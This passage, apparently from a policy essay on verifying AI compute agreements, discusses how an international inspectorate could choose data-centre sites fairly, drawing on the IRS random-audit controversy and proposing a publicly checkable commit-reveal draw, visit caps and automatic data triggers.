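Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of choosing which claimants to audit. When they selected by total unpaid tax, Black claimants faced fewer audits than others. This method would also have uncovered more unpaid tax, though each audit would have cost more.

An AI inspectorate would face a similar choice about what its risk score should measure, and that choice would affect which countries it inspected most, even if the score did not include nationality. If it scored sites on the risk of missing chips, it would send more inspectors to countries that import through resellers, because their records have more gaps. If it scored sites on the greatest harm they could cause, it would send more inspectors to giant campuses, mainly in the United States and China.

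Ownership could have the same effect. Suppose two countries each have 200 sites. State-linked companies own 60 per cent of the sites in one country and 10 per cent in the other, and state ownership doubles a site's weight in the draw. The country with more state ownership would receive about 24 of 40 visits and the other about 16, even if both had the same number of sites in violation.

Differences between chip suppliers can also bias the choice of sites. Chips from a company that opens its order books will leave few unexplained gaps in the records. If another company refuses and sells mostly in its home country, a penalty for missing records will fall mainly on sites there.

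Uneven intelligence coverage is harder to notice. If foreign agencies watch one country ten times as closely as another, they may send ten times as many tips about it even if both cheat equally often. Comparing the tips' success rates would not expose the problem, because the tips could be equally accurate for both countries, and violators missed in the less-watched country would not appear in the results.

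Random visits could reveal this, but slowly. With 100 random visits in each country, an inspectorate could barely distinguish a 10 per cent rate of false declarations in one from a 20 per cent rate in the other. If state-owned sites turned out to be no worse than others, the inspectorate should drop ownership from the score; otherwise, it would have evidence to show the government that complained.

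### Doubts about random selection

A random draw avoids arguments over selection criteria, but people may doubt that it was random. In 2022 The New York Times revealed that the IRS had chosen both James Comey, a former FBI director, and Andrew McCabe, a former acting director, for its random audits. President Trump openly disdained both men, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog finds no wrongdoing in Comey and McCabe getting picked for audits*. The IRS commissioner and members of Congress asked the Treasury's tax watchdog, TIGTA, to investigate.

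TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) describes a draw from 88 groups of taxpayers. For the two years in question, a taxpayer's chance of selection ranged from 1 in 65,005 to 1 in 138, depending on the group. The odds of the IRS picking both Comey's 2017 return and McCabe's 2019 return ranged from about 1 in 3.8 billion, if both men were in the group with the lowest chance, to about 1 in 28,000, if both were in the group with the highest.

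Even those figures make the coincidence look more remarkable than it was, because people would have been just as suspicious if other critics of the president had been selected. If 50 prominent critics each had a 1 in 150 chance of selection in each of the two years, the chance of at least two selections would be 14 per cent.

TIGTA concluded that the original samples, each of about 11,000 returns, were random. The IRS's software starts from a "seed", a number that determines the whole sequence of random numbers. A contractor who had not worked on the original draws repeated several months of them with the original seeds and selected the same tax returns.

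But the IRS then ran short of staff and cut each sample to 4,000 with another random draw, without recording the new seeds in advance. An official who tried enough seeds could have found one that kept a particular person in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct, but part of the passage about these seeds is redacted in the public version of its report. IRS officials acknowledged that they could choose seeds "in a more public fashion", for example in front of outside observers.

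The review also found a programming error that had gone unnoticed since 2010. The samples were still random, but they contained different taxpayers than the correct program would have chosen.

An AI inspectorate would face similar suspicion, because a fair draw can look unfair. If two rival blocs have equal numbers of sites and the inspectorate draws ten at random, there is about an 11 per cent chance that one bloc will get at least eight of the visits.

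### A draw that anyone can check

The inspectorate could make cheating detectable by fixing everything under its control before a public random number appears. The draw would work like this:

1. The inspectorate freezes the list of sites and gives each site numbered tickets, with more tickets for higher scores. It also fixes the computer program for the draw.
2. It chooses a long secret number and puts it in a sealed file with the list and the program.
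3. It publishes a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The code doesn't reveal what the file contains.
4. It names a future public number that it can't influence, such as the result of a particular national lottery.
5. After the lottery, the program combines the public and secret numbers to put all the sites in a random order. Inspectors work down this list.
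6. After the year's last visit, the inspectorate opens the file. Auditors check it against the fingerprint and repeat the draw.

Suppose, for example, that there are 1,000 tickets, the secret number is 618 and the lottery produces 905. The sum is 1,523. Subtracting 1,000 leaves 523, so inspectors visit the site with ticket 523. The inspectorate could not have steered the result, because it committed to 618 before anyone knew the lottery number. A real secret number would have to be much longer, or someone could try every possibility until one matched the fingerprint.

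The secret number stops operators from calculating the result themselves and preparing for a visit. Putting all the sites in order also avoids the IRS's problem with its second draw. If money runs short, inspectors drop the visits at the bottom of the list.

This method proves only that the draw followed the list, not that the scores were fair. Staff could still leave a site off the list, so each state should receive a sealed record of its own entries. States would have to wait until the end of the year for proof, and the inspectorate would need to agree beforehand that losing the file or refusing to open it would count as a failed draw. Staff who learned the order early could also warn an operator.

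### What other remedies would cost

Publishing the criteria lets governments check for bias themselves, but it also helps operators manipulate their scores. Minimums and caps on visits per country are easier for everyone to check, though they can move many visits away from the countries with the most sites. Suppose an inspectorate makes 60 visits a year to 400 sites. Two large countries have 150 sites each, and 20 small countries have five each.

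| Rule | Chance of a visit at a site in the large countries | Chance at a site in the small countries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random draw | 15% | 15% |
| One visit to each small country, the rest to the large ones | 13% | 20% |
| No more than ten visits to any country | 6.7% | 40% |

The minimum barely reduces the chance of a visit in the large countries, while the cap cuts it by more than half. A minimum for each region would require fewer visits than one for each country, but a country could go uninspected for years while its neighbours were visited. The inspectorate could prevent this by also limiting the time between visits to any one country, as the OPCW's guidelines do.

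Written reasons for each visit would help answer complaints about staff. A file would record the site's score at the time, its place in the random draw or the grade of the tip, and the name of the official who approved the visit. Staff who skipped a high-scoring site would also have to explain why. These files would be valuable to spies, and the inspectorate could not show an accused government the parts that might expose a source.

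Outside auditors with security clearance could read those parts instead. They could also remove country names from a sample of files, ask a second team to choose sites from them, and compare its choices with the original ones. This test would work poorly for giant campuses, which specialists would recognise from the chip counts alone. States would also have to agree on the auditors, and the public might see only a censored report, as happened with the IRS.

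Auditing the inspectorate could not make the information it receives from outside balanced. But the inspectorate could publish how many visits followed tips and how often inspectors found what the tips alleged, without naming who supplied them. A government could then see whether tips were usually wrong, though not whether they came mainly from its rivals.

### Automatic triggers instead of accusations

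In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose letting data trigger an inspection, so that no state has to accuse another. They want a new inspectorate to monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services. An unusual pattern in computing would automatically give inspectors the right to make a challenge inspection. They argue that states have historically not demanded such inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally.

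Andersson Sundén and colleagues base their wider design on 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Inspectors from an international body were used in 47 per cent of the arrangements in treaties among many states, compared with 5 per cent in treaties between two states. The researchers suggest that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. However, their figures measure how often states chose such inspectors, not whether governments accepted the findings, and Iran has dismissed the IAEA as biased.

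Automatic triggers would remove one source of bias, since an ally's site would set off the same alarm as a rival's. But someone would have to choose the threshold, and states would probably argue about that instead. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave calibration to later work. If each innocent site set off the alarm once every 50 years on average, 1,000 such sites would lead to 20 needless inspections a year.

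Countries that supplied more data, such as detailed electricity records, would trigger more inspections than countries that kept theirs secret, so refusing to supply data would also have to count as a trigger. If the suspected state or its allies could veto an inspection after it was triggered, the inspectorate would again need their permission. The agreement could instead let each inspection go ahead unless a large majority of states voted to stop it.
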